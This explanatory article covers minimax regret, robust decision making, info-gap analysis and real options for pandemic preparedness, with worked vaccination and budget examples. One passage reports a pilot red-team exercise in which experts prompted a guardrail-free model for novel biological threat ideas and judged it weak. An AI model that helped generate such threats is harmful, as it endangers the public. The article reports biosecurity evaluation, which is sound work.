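# Minimax regret, robust decision making, info-gap analysis and real options for preparing against unknown hazards

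## The decision problem and the four methods

Minimax regret, robust decision making, info-gap analysis and real-options valuation are methods for choosing among plans when nobody knows the future well enough to calculate the best one. Governments face this problem whenever they set money aside for dangers that have yet to appear. Statisticians, policy analysts, engineers and financial economists developed the methods largely independently, and researchers have since applied all four to epidemics.

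Suppose a health ministry has a fixed sum to spend. It can buy generic preparedness, meaning capacity that helps against many hazards, such as disease surveillance, protective equipment or factories that can change what they make. Or it can make a specific bet, which helps greatly against one named hazard and little against others. A stockpile of vaccine against one virus is a specific bet. It would save far more lives than protective equipment and surveillance if that virus came, but would go unused if a different hazard came instead.

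### Why expected value stalls

The usual tool for such a choice is expected value. For each option, an analyst estimates the loss under every outcome considered, multiplies each loss by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The analyst then chooses the option with the smallest total. Insurers can price fire insurance this way because they have records of how many houses burn each year. A ministry planning against an engineered pathogen has no comparable record from which to estimate probabilities.

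Analysts often use models to fill the gap, but a model of an epidemic can leave out a good deal. In March 2020 the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team published forecasts for Britain and the United States that compared slowing the spread of the virus with driving case numbers down and keeping them low. The team recommended the second policy, called suppression, and press coverage suggested that both governments turned sharply towards it as a result. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, the economist Manski (2020) objected that the forecasts were too weak a basis for that choice. The team had excluded economic costs, as it openly stated, and had assumed what share of households would comply with each measure instead of modelling how people respond to an epidemic. Economists then combined models of the economy with models of the disease, but Manski thought they had little evidence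 on which to base them.

The basic facts about the disease were just as uncertain, even though laboratories were testing for it every day. Manski and the econometrician Francesca Molinari worked out what the test results of spring 2020 implied under fairly weak assumptions, for example that infection was less common among untested people than among tested ones. They found that by 24 April between 0.4% and 52.5% of people in Illinois had been infected, and between 1.7% and 61.8% in New York. In Italy the disease could have killed between 0.1% and 7.7% of those it infected. Stronger assumptions would have narrowed these ranges, but none was generally accepted.

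Other hazards are ones nobody has thought of, so an analyst cannot assign them probabilities. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that, besides the rival explanations scientists can think of, there are probably many others that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". Mill was writing about scientific hypotheses, but his point also applies to hazards.

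Risk, in its most common technical sense, means that the decision maker knows the probabilities, as at a roulette wheel. Ambiguity means that the decision maker can list the outcomes but does not know their probabilities, as when drawing from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. Deep uncertainty is a broader term for cases where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of the problem or the probabilities in it. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. That disagreement matters when a budget trades deaths against lost income, but better evidence about hazards would not settle it because it is about aims.

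Possibilities that the planner hasn't listed are a separate difficulty from unknown odds. Decision theory starts from what Manski calls the state space, a list of every state of the world that the planner believes could occur. A longer list expresses less knowledge, because the planner has ruled out fewer states. But even a planner with a long list and no idea of the odds has described each state well enough to ask what a stockpile would do against it.

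### What AI-accelerated science adds

Marchau, Walker and colleagues wrote in *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2019) that decision makers had good reason to feel less and less confident about anticipating technological change. Two announcements from the autumn of 2026 make that worry more specific.

On 23 September Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported that Claude had found an undescribed enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, recounts that staff gave Claude one brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search ran for 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions without human input, and ended with 19 reports for people to review.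 An agent made the discovery on a side path, when it was reading raw DNA and noticed a run of repeats that resembled CRISPR, the bacterial sequence behind today's gene editing. Anthropic does not know what the system does and has not yet shown that the enzyme is active.

Hunt (2026) reported on 8 October, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that the announcement had stirred controversy. However that dispute is settled, the enzyme system remains an example of a finding whose uses nobody can yet state. Nothing suggests that the system is dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares it with CRISPR, which biologists first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA and which later became the foundation of gene-editing medicines. When biologists first noticed the repeat, a planner listing future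 technologies would have had no reason to include gene editing.

The second announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November, reported that general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. A protein that binds to a chosen target can be the starting point for a drug, so this skill could shorten the wait for a countermeasure to a new pathogen. That would favour a ministry that had kept its factories adaptable, but the same skill could also widen the range of hazards it must prepare for.

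OpenAI takes that second possibility seriously. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the safety document for the company's November models, which explains that OpenAI tests whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology because scientific creativity might open up threatening lines of research that are "hard to anticipate". In a pilot exercise, two experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended prompts to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without guardrails. They judged the model weak at the task. It struggled to combine known concepts into anything novel. The exercise covered only one model and imitated an adversary without specialist knowledge, so it gives planners some reassurance in 2026 but no basis for calculating a probability for 2030.

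### Choices, futures and losses

All four methods can start from choices, futures and losses. A choice is something the planner can do. A future, or state, is one complete way the unknown facts could turn out. A loss is the harm that results from a given choice in a given future. The table below shows illustrative losses, in billions of dollars, for two choices that cost the same.

| | The named hazard arrives | A different hazard arrives |
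|---|---|---|
| Generic preparedness | loss 60, regret 50 | loss 70, regret 0 |
| Specific bet | loss 10, regret 0 | loss 100, regret 30 |

The right-hand column is a residual state, which stands for every future the planner has not listed. Regret is how much worse a choice does in a given future than the best available choice for that future. If the named hazard arrives, the specific bet loses 10 and generic preparedness loses 60, so a ministry that chose generic preparedness has a regret of 50.

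Neither choice dominates the other. One choice dominates another if it does at least as well in every future and better in some. A sensible planner first eliminates dominated choices, then needs a rule for choosing among the rest, and different rules can lead to different choices.

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard that arrives is the named one. The expected loss from generic preparedness is 60*p* + 70(1 − *p*), or 70 − 10*p*. The expected loss from the specific bet is 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 90*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 3/8, so the specific bet has the lower expected loss if the planner puts *p* above 37.5%. Adding a future in which no hazard arrives would not change this, because the money is spent either way. How to divide the budget therefore depends only on the relative odds of the two hazards, though the ministry would need the probability of any hazard arriving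 at all to decide how large the budget should be.

Maximin uses no probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst loss is 70 under generic preparedness and 100 under the specific bet, so maximin picks generic preparedness. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret over all futures is smallest. The largest regret is 50 under generic preparedness and 30 under the specific bet, so minimax regret picks the specific bet.

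Manski notes that people sometimes confuse these two rules, although they agree only in special cases. The specific bet would save 50 billion if the named hazard came. Minimax regret counts that saving, but maximin ignores it because both choices have their worst outcome in the other column. Minimax regret is also more sensitive to how well general measures work against the named hazard. If they cut the loss from that hazard to 35 billion instead of 60 billion, the largest regret from generic preparedness falls to 25 billion, and minimax regret switches to generic preparedness. Maximin picks generic preparedness in both cases.

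### The four methods

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, in a review of work by Abraham Wald. Wald had based his theory of statistical decisions on maximin, a more pessimistic rule. The user of minimax regret lists the choices, the possible futures and the loss for each pairing of the two. The rule then selects one choice or, in some versions, divides people or places among several. Manski, who has applied it to vaccination, policing and bank regulation, describes the result as the policy "uniformly nearest to optimal".

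Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out robust decision making (RDM) in the early 2000s at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with planning around a single best-estimate future. The user needs at least one simulation model, wide ranges for its uncertain inputs, some candidate plans and a standard for what counts as failure. Analysts test the plans in many simulated futures, which *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) calls a stress test. They then identify the conditions under which each plan fails and use them to revise the plans. The decision-makers still have to choose between the revised plans.

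Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap analysis and published the main book on it in 2001. The user starts with a best estimate, however poor, and sets an outcome that the plan must achieve, such as no more than a certain number of deaths. The analysis then measures each choice's robustness, which is how far reality can differ from the estimate before that choice misses the required outcome.

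A real option is the right, acquired by investing now, to take a practical step later without being obliged to. The finance scholar Stewart Myers coined the term in 1977, borrowing from the theory of options on shares. For example, a firm that buys the plot next to its factory can expand there if demand grows, and loses at most the price of the land if it doesn't. Valuing a real option requires the costs of the first investment and the later step, some account of what the owner will learn in between and, usually, probabilities for what they might learn. The result is the monetary value of keeping the step open. Of the four methods, real-options valuation depends most on numbers that planners lack under deep uncertainty.

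### Whether to use rough probabilities anyway

Many decision theorists would say that the ministry should write down its best guess at the probability and calculate from it. Savage gave the best-known argument for this in 1954, three years after he proposed minimax regret. He proved that a person whose preferences meet a short list of consistency conditions chooses as if they held definite probabilities and maximised expected utility. A consistent ministry that picks the specific bet in the table is acting as though *p* were at least 3/8, so it might as well state its figure and let others challenge it.

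Rough estimates are also often enough to make the decision. If every expert the ministry consults puts *p* below 20%, generic preparedness has the lower expected loss, even if they disagree about the exact value.

Manski accepts that this approach is compelling for a planner who can put forward credible probabilities, but the planner may not have the knowledge to do so. Some statisticians then suggest a default, such as equal probabilities for all futures. No default has won general agreement, and the table shows one reason why. With two futures, equal probabilities make *p* one half and favour the specific bet. If the ministry splits "a different hazard" into a different virus and a different bacterium, with the same losses in each, equal probabilities reduce *p* to one third and favour generic preparedness, even though only the description of the futures has changed. Minimax regret gives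 the same answer before and after the split.

People also tend to start treating placeholder numbers as facts. When the US Food and Drug Administration estimated in 2020 how far people could trust a positive antibody test, it assumed that 5% of the population had been infected, while stating that it did not know the true share. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If a test is right 95% of the time for infected and uninfected people alike, half of its positive results are correct when 5% of the population has been infected, and about 83% are correct when 20% has. Manski calls exact predictions with weak support "incredible certitude". Lempert (2025) adds in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that, under deep uncertainty, analysis built on predictions can undermine trust as well as lead to poor decisions.

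These objections are less serious for the break-even figure than for a point estimate, because planners only have to judge whether *p* is above or below 37.5%. If the experts' estimates fall on both sides, the calculation clearly cannot help. The break-even figure still depends on the losses, and those in the right-hand column are for a hazard that nobody has specified. Planners therefore have to guess how much masks and monitoring would help against that hazard, even if they don't estimate its odds. If this generic preparedness would hold the loss to 50 instead of 70, the break-even probability rises from 37.5% to 50%, and the two choices tie on minimax regret.

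## Minimax regret: vaccination when the effect on spread is unknown

Savage proposed minimax regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Wald had thought it reasonable to guard against the worst loss when the probabilities were unknown. But if one future is so bad that every choice does badly in it, maximin may rank the choices by that future alone. Savage's rule avoids this by subtracting, from each choice's loss in each future, the loss that the best choice for that future would have suffered.

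Savage later lost faith in the idea, and by 1972 he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of a rival school of statistics. Manski took up minimax regret for public policy in the 2000s, and vaccination became one of his main applications.

### What one past season reveals

*How can policymakers cope with ambiguity?* (Medical Xpress, 2010) quotes Manski describing a health official who does not know how much disease a vaccine would prevent if given to different fractions of the population. A randomised trial can measure how well the vaccine protects the people who receive it, but it provides much less information about how much vaccinating them protects everyone else, because it shows what happens only at the vaccination rate used in the trial.

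*Vaccination with partial knowledge of external effectiveness* (Manski, 2010) assumes that the planner knows the illness rate among unvaccinated people at only one past vaccination rate, and knows that this illness rate does not rise when more people are vaccinated. The planner does not know how fast it falls.

Call the past vaccination rate *r* and the illness rate among the unvaccinated at that time *q*. The planner must choose a new rate *v*, and the illness rate among the unvaccinated will then be *p*(*v*), which is unknown. Let a case of illness cost 1 and a vaccination cost *c*, which is less than 1. If the vaccine always protects the person who receives it, which keeps the algebra short, the cost per head of population is

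*C*(*v*) = *cv* + (1 − *v*)*p*(*v*)

A future here is one complete curve *p*(*v*) that never rises and equals *q* at *r*. The illness rate could be anything from 0 to *q* above *r*, and anything from *q* to 1 below it.

All this assumes that the new population would respond to vaccination as the old one did. Manski considers this assumption most credible when the old population is a recent cohort of the new one, but no such cohort exists in a pathogen's first season. He also warns that the assumption may fail if the two populations differ in size or social structure.

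### Eliminating dominated rates

Suppose a million people live in a region where 20% were vaccinated last season and 30% of the rest fell ill. A case costs $1,000 and a vaccination $100, so *c* is 0.1. If 20% or fewer are vaccinated, at least 30% of the unvaccinated will fall ill, so leaving someone unvaccinated costs at least $300 on average. Vaccinating everyone is therefore cheaper than vaccinating 20% or fewer, whatever the curve looks like, and the planner can discard those rates. The planner cannot rule out any rate above 20%, because the disease might die out at exactly that rate.

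If each vaccination costs $400 instead, the planner can rule out vaccination rates above 80%. Staying at 20% would certainly cost $320 million ($80 million for vaccination and $240 million for illness), and vaccinating more than 80% of people would cost more than that even if it stopped the disease completely.

In general, rates up to *r* are dominated when *c* is below *q*, and rates of at least *r* + (1 − *r*)*q*/*c* are dominated when *c* is above *q*.

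### How the two rules choose among the rest

Maximin compares values of *v* by their cost at the highest possible illness rate. Above *r* that rate is *q*, so the worst cost is *cv* + (1 − *v*)*q*. With the $100 vaccine, the worst cost falls as *v* rises, so the maximin choice is to vaccinate everyone. With the $400 vaccine, the worst cost rises with *v*, so the maximin choice is to stay at 20%. Going below 20% would be worse, since everyone left unvaccinated might then fall ill.

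Minimax regret balances two possible mistakes. The disease might have died out at a rate just above *r*, in which case the planner has wasted money on the remaining *v* − *r* and has a regret of *c*(*v* − *r*). Or the illness rate might stay at *q* all the way up to *v* and drop to zero just beyond it. A few more vaccinations would then have prevented every remaining case, and the regret is (1 − *v*)*q*. The first regret grows with *v* and the second shrinks, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

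*v* = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *q*/(*q* + *c*)

For the $100 vaccine this gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%.

| Vaccination rate | Largest cost ($ million) | Largest regret ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (dominated) | 260 | 240 |
| 50% | 200 | 150 |
| 80% | 140 | 60 |
| 100% | 100 | 80 |

For the $400 vaccine, the formula gives about 54%. When a vaccine costs more than *q*, the formula holds only if *r* is at most (*q*/*c*)², which is 56% here. If past uptake is higher, the planner also has to consider the regret from a future in which vaccination does not slow the spread at all.

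As the cost of a vaccination rises past $300, the share of people to vaccinate under maximin drops abruptly from 100% to 20%, while under minimax regret it falls smoothly through 60%. Using maximin amounts to assuming that vaccinating more people than last season would do nothing to protect those left unvaccinated, which the planner has no particular reason to believe. Minimax regret also accounts for the possibility that it would protect them a great deal.

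*Vaccination with Unknown Indirect Effects* (Manski, 2025) extends the analysis from identical people to a population in which people differ in how likely they are to fall ill and how much illness would harm them.

### The Covid-19 version

By the end of 2020, the effect on spread was one of several unknowns. Manski (2021), in *Vaccination Planning Under Uncertainty, With Application to Covid-19*, also considered uncertainty about the share of people still susceptible, the vaccine's effectiveness, the harm and expense of illness and vaccination (including side effects), and the number of people who would volunteer. Of these, only the vaccine's direct protection had fairly firm evidence, from trials that put it at about 95%.

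To handle so many unknowns, Manski replaced the free curve with a simple model. Infection spreads until the share of people who cannot transmit it reaches the herd immunity threshold, *h*, and then stops at once. If *S* is the susceptible share of the population and *μ* is the probability that vaccination stops a susceptible person from transmitting the virus, the population reaches the threshold when

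*v* = (*h* − 1 + *S*)/(*μS*)

Manski's illustrative values were 0.7 for *h*, 0.73 for *S* and 0.8 for *μ*, with a case of illness costing ten times as much as a vaccination. With these values, the threshold is a vaccination rate of 73.6%. Each vaccination saves more than it costs until the rate reaches that threshold, after which further vaccinations only add cost. A planner who trusted these values would therefore vaccinate 73.6% of people.

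Manski did not trust these values, so he replaced them with ranges. The susceptible share could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, and the threshold from 60% to 80%. Protection against transmission could be 70% to 90% as strong as protection against illness, and a vaccination could cost 5% to 20% as much as a case. The problem could no longer be solved with algebra, so a computer program searched a grid of combinations. The maximin choice was to vaccinate everyone, while the minimax-regret choice was to vaccinate about 74%.

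In practice, American states could only require vaccination or leave it to individuals. Manski reported a maximum regret of 0.2 for a mandate, on a scale where one case per person is a loss of 1. Voluntary vaccination had a lower maximum regret if the planner was certain that at least 63% of people would get vaccinated. A Gallup poll in November 2020 suggested that 58% would.

The figure of 0.2 does not fit the ranges in the paper. A mandate could waste that much only if the disease would have stopped without any vaccination, but in those ranges existing immunity is at most 50% and the threshold is at least 60%. Recalculated from the same ranges, the largest regret for a mandate is about 0.15 and the minimax-regret rate is about 82%. Voluntary vaccination then does better than a mandate only if uptake is above about 74%. The two rules still disagree, but by less than Manski reported.

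The model also assumed that people who had recovered could not catch the disease again, and it left out the evolution of resistant variants. By the end of 2021 the Omicron variant was reinfecting people who had recovered, a possibility the model did not include.

### Splitting people between two treatments

In both versions of the vaccination problem, the minimax-regret rate was between the extremes. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) sets out a more general result of this kind, which he first published in 2007. A health authority has two treatments, A and B, for a large group of patients whom it cannot tell apart, and it does not know which treatment is better on average. It can give everyone the same treatment, or randomly assign any proportion of patients to A and the rest to B.

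Let *M*(A) be the largest amount by which A could turn out to be better than B, and *M*(B) the largest amount by which B could turn out to be better than A. If a fraction *δ* of patients receive B and A is better by the full *M*(A), the regret is *δM*(A). If B is better by the full *M*(B), the regret falls on the patients who received A and is (1 − *δ*)*M*(B). Setting the two equal gives Manski's formula for the fraction who should receive B:

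*δ* = *M*(B)/[*M*(A) + *M*(B)]

Often the authority knows only a range for each treatment's average benefit, from *α*L to *α*U for A and from *β*L to *β*U for B. If either treatment could be at its best while the other is at its worst, then *M*(A) is *α*U − *β*L and *M*(B) is *β*U − *α*L.

The fraction is above zero and below one as long as either treatment could be better. Maximizing expected value gives everyone the same treatment unless the two tie. Maximin also usually gives everyone the same treatment, the one whose lowest possible benefit is higher.

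### Dividing a preparedness budget

The same formula applies to dividing the health ministry's budget in the opening example. The specific bet is better by $50 billion if the named hazard arrives, and generic preparedness is better by $30 billion if a different hazard arrives. Under minimax regret, the ministry therefore spends 50/80 of the budget, or 62.5%, on the specific bet and 37.5% on generic preparedness. Its regret is then $18.75 billion whichever hazard arrives, whereas spending everything on the specific bet could lead to a regret of $30 billion. Under maximin, the ministry would still spend everything on generic preparedness.

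The generic share equals the break-even probability of 37.5%, because both are 30/(30 + 50). A planner who rejects probabilities therefore uses the same two numbers, 30 and 50, as one who wants to know how confident to be in the named hazard.

These shares depend on how much each measure could gain, not on how likely that gain is. If the specific bet could save $270 billion more than generic preparedness, its share would rise to 90%, even if most experts thought the named hazard far-fetched. An advocate for a particular stockpile can exploit this by describing a catastrophic outbreak that only that stockpile would stop. The ministry therefore needs a separate standard for deciding which futures are credible enough to list.

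The case for splitting the money also assumes that half the spending buys half the benefit. That is plausible for masks or courses of a drug, but a half-built vaccine factory makes no vaccine. If running two programmes instead of one also adds a fixed cost to the ministry's losses, splitting has the smaller largest regret only when that cost is below $11.25 billion, the difference between $30 billion without a split and $18.75 billion with one.

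The exact shares depend on linear welfare, meaning that each extra billion of loss counts the same however large the total. A government might reasonably care more about the last billion of a catastrophe than about the first. Manski shows that minimax regret still divides people between two treatments whenever welfare rises continuously with the average benefit, but in different proportions from the linear case. This result concerns how society values the total benefit, and does not cover programmes that achieve nothing until they reach a certain size.

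The result is weaker when there are more than two options, as there are for most ministries. The econometrician Jörg Stoye found in 2007 that with three or more treatments, minimax regret often divides people among them but sometimes gives everyone the same one. A ministry choosing between surveillance and a dozen stockpiles would have to calculate the minimax-regret choice for its own case.

Splitting patients between medical treatments also creates a randomised experiment. The authority can compare the results of A and B and adjust the proportions for the next group, which Manski calls adaptive diversification. In 2020 Manski suggested doing this with Covid-19 policies by trying different measures in different places. A preparedness budget offers much less chance to learn, because nobody finds out how well a stockpile works against a hazard that hasn't occurred.

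Some people object that giving identical patients different treatments is unfair. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, though he accepts that they end up with different treatments. Dividing a budget between masks and a vaccine stockpile does not raise this problem in the same form.

### Options that nobody chooses

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the best-known objection to minimax regret in 1954. Regret compares each option with the best one available in each future, so it depends on which other options are available. A new option that does better than all the others in one future raises their regret in that future. This can change which of the original options has the smallest maximum regret, even if the new option is not chosen. Adding an option never changes how expected value or maximin ranks the original ones, because both score each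 option on its own losses.

The Covid-19 comparison also depends on which policies are available. Manski measured a mandate and voluntary vaccination against the best of all possible vaccination rates, including rates that a state with only those two policies could not order. If the state compares the two policies only with each other, using the ranges in the paper, the mandate has the lower maximum regret whenever voluntary uptake is below 100%.

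Manski replied in 2011 that a planner has one decision to make and wants it to turn out well, and that consistency across menus the planner will never face has no value of its own. A tendency to pick bad policies would count against minimax regret, but breaking Chernoff's condition does not lead the rule to pick a dominated policy. If it selects a single option, that option is undominated, and if several tie, at least one of them is generally undominated. Manski takes a similar view of Savage's 1954 consistency conditions, arguing that theorems of that kind should not be read as instructions for making decisions.

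The reply is convincing for the choice of a vaccination rate, because the options already include every rate from 0% to 100% and nobody can add another. Preparedness budgets are more open to manipulation, because officials decide which proposals reach the minister. An official who wanted a particular programme could change the result by adding a proposal that had no chance of being chosen. Avoiding dominated options is also a weak requirement. In the ministry's example, generic preparedness, the specific bet and every split between them all meet it, so it cannot determine which of them an extra proposal should be allowed to displace.

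## Minimax regret when the hazard is not on the list

A ministry has to list possible futures before it can calculate regret, and standard minimax regret treats that list as complete. It therefore ignores any hazard left off the list, while counting every listed hazard in full, however far-fetched. In April 2026 Manski wrote that decision theory does not attempt the "hugely difficult" problem of possibilities nobody has conceived. By November, Dominitz and Manski (2026) had proposed a way to attempt it in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*.

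The two economists give every listed future a degree of membership between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the planner considers it impossible. The term comes from fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965 and which allows something to belong partly to a set. The two economists also give a degree to the residual state, the catch-all for unlisted futures. In 2003 the economist Mark Machina described such a catch-all as having a label like "none of the above" and "a very ill-defined consequence". The degrees need not add up to one.

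A residual state would have been useful in Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent's study of American monetary policy. They modelled the Federal Reserve from 1960 onwards as dividing its belief among three theories of the economy. Economists had not yet developed two of those theories at the end of 1959. Cogley and Sargent acknowledged this problem and therefore started each of the two at a probability of 1%. Dominitz and Manski think both belonged in the residual state at that date.

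### Weighting regret by membership

The new rule multiplies a choice's regret in each future by that future's degree of membership. It then selects the choice whose largest weighted regret is smallest. If every listed future has the same membership, this is ordinary minimax regret. Otherwise, a future with low membership can still determine the choice, but only if the regret in it is large enough to offset its low weight.

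The weights also limit what an advocate can gain by describing a catastrophic outbreak. Under ordinary minimax regret, the stockpile received 90% of the budget because it could save $270 billion more than generic preparedness in that outbreak. If the ministry gives the outbreak a membership of 0.1 and the other future a membership of 1, the $270 billion counts as $27 billion. Generic preparedness keeps its full $30 billion advantage in the other future, so the stockpile's share falls to 47%.

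Dominitz and Manski illustrate the rule with a medical decision. A doctor must choose between watching a patient who may be ill, called surveillance, and treating the patient aggressively. Surveillance is worth 1 to a healthy patient and 0 to an ill one. Treatment always cures the illness but has side effects, so it is worth the same amount to both, somewhere between 0 and 1. If that amount is 0.7, surveillance is better when the probability of illness is below 30%, and treatment is better above that.

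Suppose the doctor does not know this probability, and three studies put it at 10%, 40% and 70%. Treatment would be a mistake if the true figure is 10%, with a regret of 0.2, and surveillance would be a mistake if it is 40% or 70%, with a regret of 0.1 or 0.4. Ordinary minimax regret therefore favours treatment, because its largest regret is smaller. But if the doctor doubts the study that found 70% and gives its result a membership of 0.4, with 1 for the other two, the regret of 0.4 is multiplied by 0.4 and falls to 0.16. The largest weighted regret is then 0.16 for surveillance and 0.2 for treatment, so weighted minimax regret favours surveillance.

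This decision needs no residual state, because a probability of illness always lies between 0 and 1. Medical statisticians usually treat every value in that range as possible. Dominitz and Manski's informal impression is that practising doctors rarely find all values equally possible.

### Why they set weighted maximin aside

Dominitz and Manski also tried weighting maximin. They wanted any rule to ignore futures with zero membership, and to keep a choice that is best for some future when that future's membership rises. Weighted maximin can fail both tests when outcomes are positive benefits. Any benefit multiplied by zero is zero, so a future with zero membership becomes the worst one for every choice, and all the choices tie.

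They give a further example in which every outcome is a loss and a rise in membership displaces the right choice. The example fails because raising a future's membership makes its weighted losses larger, and the example would work only if they shrank. When every outcome is a loss, as in the ministry's table, weighted maximin passes both tests.

There is still a good reason to avoid weighted maximin, because its result depends on the baseline from which losses are measured. If the named hazard has a membership of 1 and the different hazard 0.7, the largest weighted loss is $60 billion for generic preparedness and $70 billion for the specific bet, so weighted maximin selects generic preparedness. If every loss also includes $100 billion of damage that neither choice could prevent, the largest weighted losses become $160 billion and $140 billion, and weighted maximin selects the specific bet.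 Weighted regret stays the same, because the extra damage cancels out when the planner compares the choices within each future.

### Putting limits on the residual state

The opening table gave exact losses for the residual state, but Dominitz and Manski define a residual state as one in which nobody knows how the choices would fare. By their definition, the table's state is an ordinary future with a vague label. To represent a true residual state, they let the planner specify a set of possibilities, Ω. Each possibility *ω* in the set gives one outcome for every choice.

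Let *R*(*c*, *s*) be the regret of choice *c* in listed future *s*, and *R*(*c*, *ω*) its regret in the residual state if *ω* turns out to be right. Let *μ*(*s*) and *μ*(*r*) be the memberships of the listed future and of the residual state. The planner looks for the *c* that makes this figure smallest:

max { max over *s* of *μ*(*s*)*R*(*c*, *s*), *μ*(*r*) × max over *ω* in Ω of *R*(*c*, *ω*) }

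For each choice, the planner finds the largest weighted regret over the listed futures. The planner then multiplies the largest regret the choice could have in the residual state by that state's membership. The larger of the two results is the choice's score, and the planner picks the choice with the lowest score.

If the planner assumes nothing about the residual state, any choice could turn out worse than another by any amount, so every choice has unlimited regret and the rule cannot rank them. Setting the same limit for each choice hardly helps. If the ministry assumes only that either choice could beat the other by up to $80 billion, both have a maximum regret of at least $80 billion, which either leaves the existing preference in place or produces a tie. Unlisted hazards can favour generic preparedness only if the ministry is willing to assume that generic preparedness could outperform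 the specific bet by more than it could underperform it.

Dominitz and Manski call a limit of this kind a bounded-variation assumption. Manski and the economist John Pepper had used such limits to study how laws on the death penalty and carrying handguns affect crime. They assumed that two places' crime rates under the same law would have differed by no more than a stated amount. Researchers often make the stronger assumption that the rates would have been identical.

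Now suppose the ministry prefers the specific bet on the listed futures. Let *G* be the largest weighted regret of generic preparedness over those futures. In the residual state, let the advantage of generic preparedness over the bet lie between *L* and *H*, where a negative *L* means that the bet might do better. The score of generic preparedness is the larger of *G* and −*μ*(*r*)*L*. The bet's score is the larger of its own listed regret, which is below *G*, and *μ*(*r*)*H*. Generic preparedness can therefore draw level or overtake only through the residual state, when

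*μ*(*r*)*H* ≥ max { *G*, −*μ*(*r*)*L* }

Suppose the named hazard is the only listed future and, under an unlisted one, generic preparedness never does worse than the bet. The regret of generic preparedness under the named hazard is $50 billion, so *G* is 50 times that hazard's membership. The table gives the minimum membership of the residual state at which generic preparedness matches the bet.

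| Largest advantage of generic preparedness against an unlisted hazard ($ billion) | Membership needed if the named hazard has 1 | Membership needed if the named hazard has 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | impossible | 0.83 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

If the ministry can divide its money, and half the spending buys half the benefit even against an unknown hazard, the residual state matters at any membership above zero. With a largest advantage of $80 billion and memberships of 0.5 for the residual state and 1 for the named hazard, the ministry would put 56% of the budget into the specific bet and the rest into generic preparedness.

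### The precautionary principle as a condition on regret

Under the precautionary principle, regulators should guard against serious harm before science has fully established the causes. In *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) argue for applying it to choices between an option whose consequences are well understood and one whose consequences depend heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks makes the poorly understood option look better than it is.

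Dominitz and Manski translate this into limits on the residual state. The safe option is never worse in that state, so *L* is at least zero, and it could be much better, so *H* is large. Precaution is then the better choice when *μ*(*r*)*H* exceeds *G*, the largest weighted loss that the safe option could cause in the listed futures.

They also consider a planner who adds up membership-weighted outcomes rather than minimising the largest regret. This planner is sure to choose the safe option only if its smallest advantage, *L*, is large enough. Suppose generic preparedness could be anywhere from no better to $80 billion better against an unlisted hazard, the residual state has a membership of 0.7 and the named hazard has 1. Minimax regret selects generic preparedness, because its largest weighted regret is $50 billion, compared with $56 billion for the alternative. Adding up gives no answer,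 because the residual state could contribute anything from 0 to $56 billion in favour of generic preparedness. The minimax-regret case for precaution thus depends on *H*, the largest advantage the safe option might have, and an official who wants generic preparedness can get it selected by raising *H*.

In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) state the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb. Its strong form excludes every option open to unfavourable surprises, if a secure option exists. Without that condition, the rule might forbid everything, which was the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection to the principle. A milder form accepts a risky option if it includes a fallback that limits the damage. For example, a regulator can commission a study of a proposed project and reject the project if the study finds a grave hazard, losing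 only the cost of the study.

A health ministry has no secure option, because masks and monitoring could fail against an unlisted hazard, just as a vaccine could. A regulator can avoid a project's surprises by refusing permission, but a ministry has no equivalent way to avoid a pandemic. Dominitz and Manski's condition still applies, because it depends only on the difference between the two choices' outcomes.

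It also allows degrees of concern, unlike the model in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise* (Grant and Quiggin, 2014). That model ranks any option open to an unforeseen bad surprise below the worst known outcome, however slight the suspicion. When all the options are open to such surprises, it compares them as though the surprise brought that worst known outcome. If both of the ministry's choices were exposed, the ministry would therefore choose between them based on the named hazard and buy the specific bet.

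### Whether membership is a probability in disguise

Dominitz and Manski leave the memberships to the planner's judgement, informed by theory and evidence, and acknowledge that a planner may find it hard to choose one for the residual state. Grant and Quiggin give a reason to set it above zero. People keep discovering possibilities they had not considered, so experience supports believing that more remain. They hold that this reasoning does not yield well-defined probabilities. It also does not show whether a membership should be 0.3 or 0.6.

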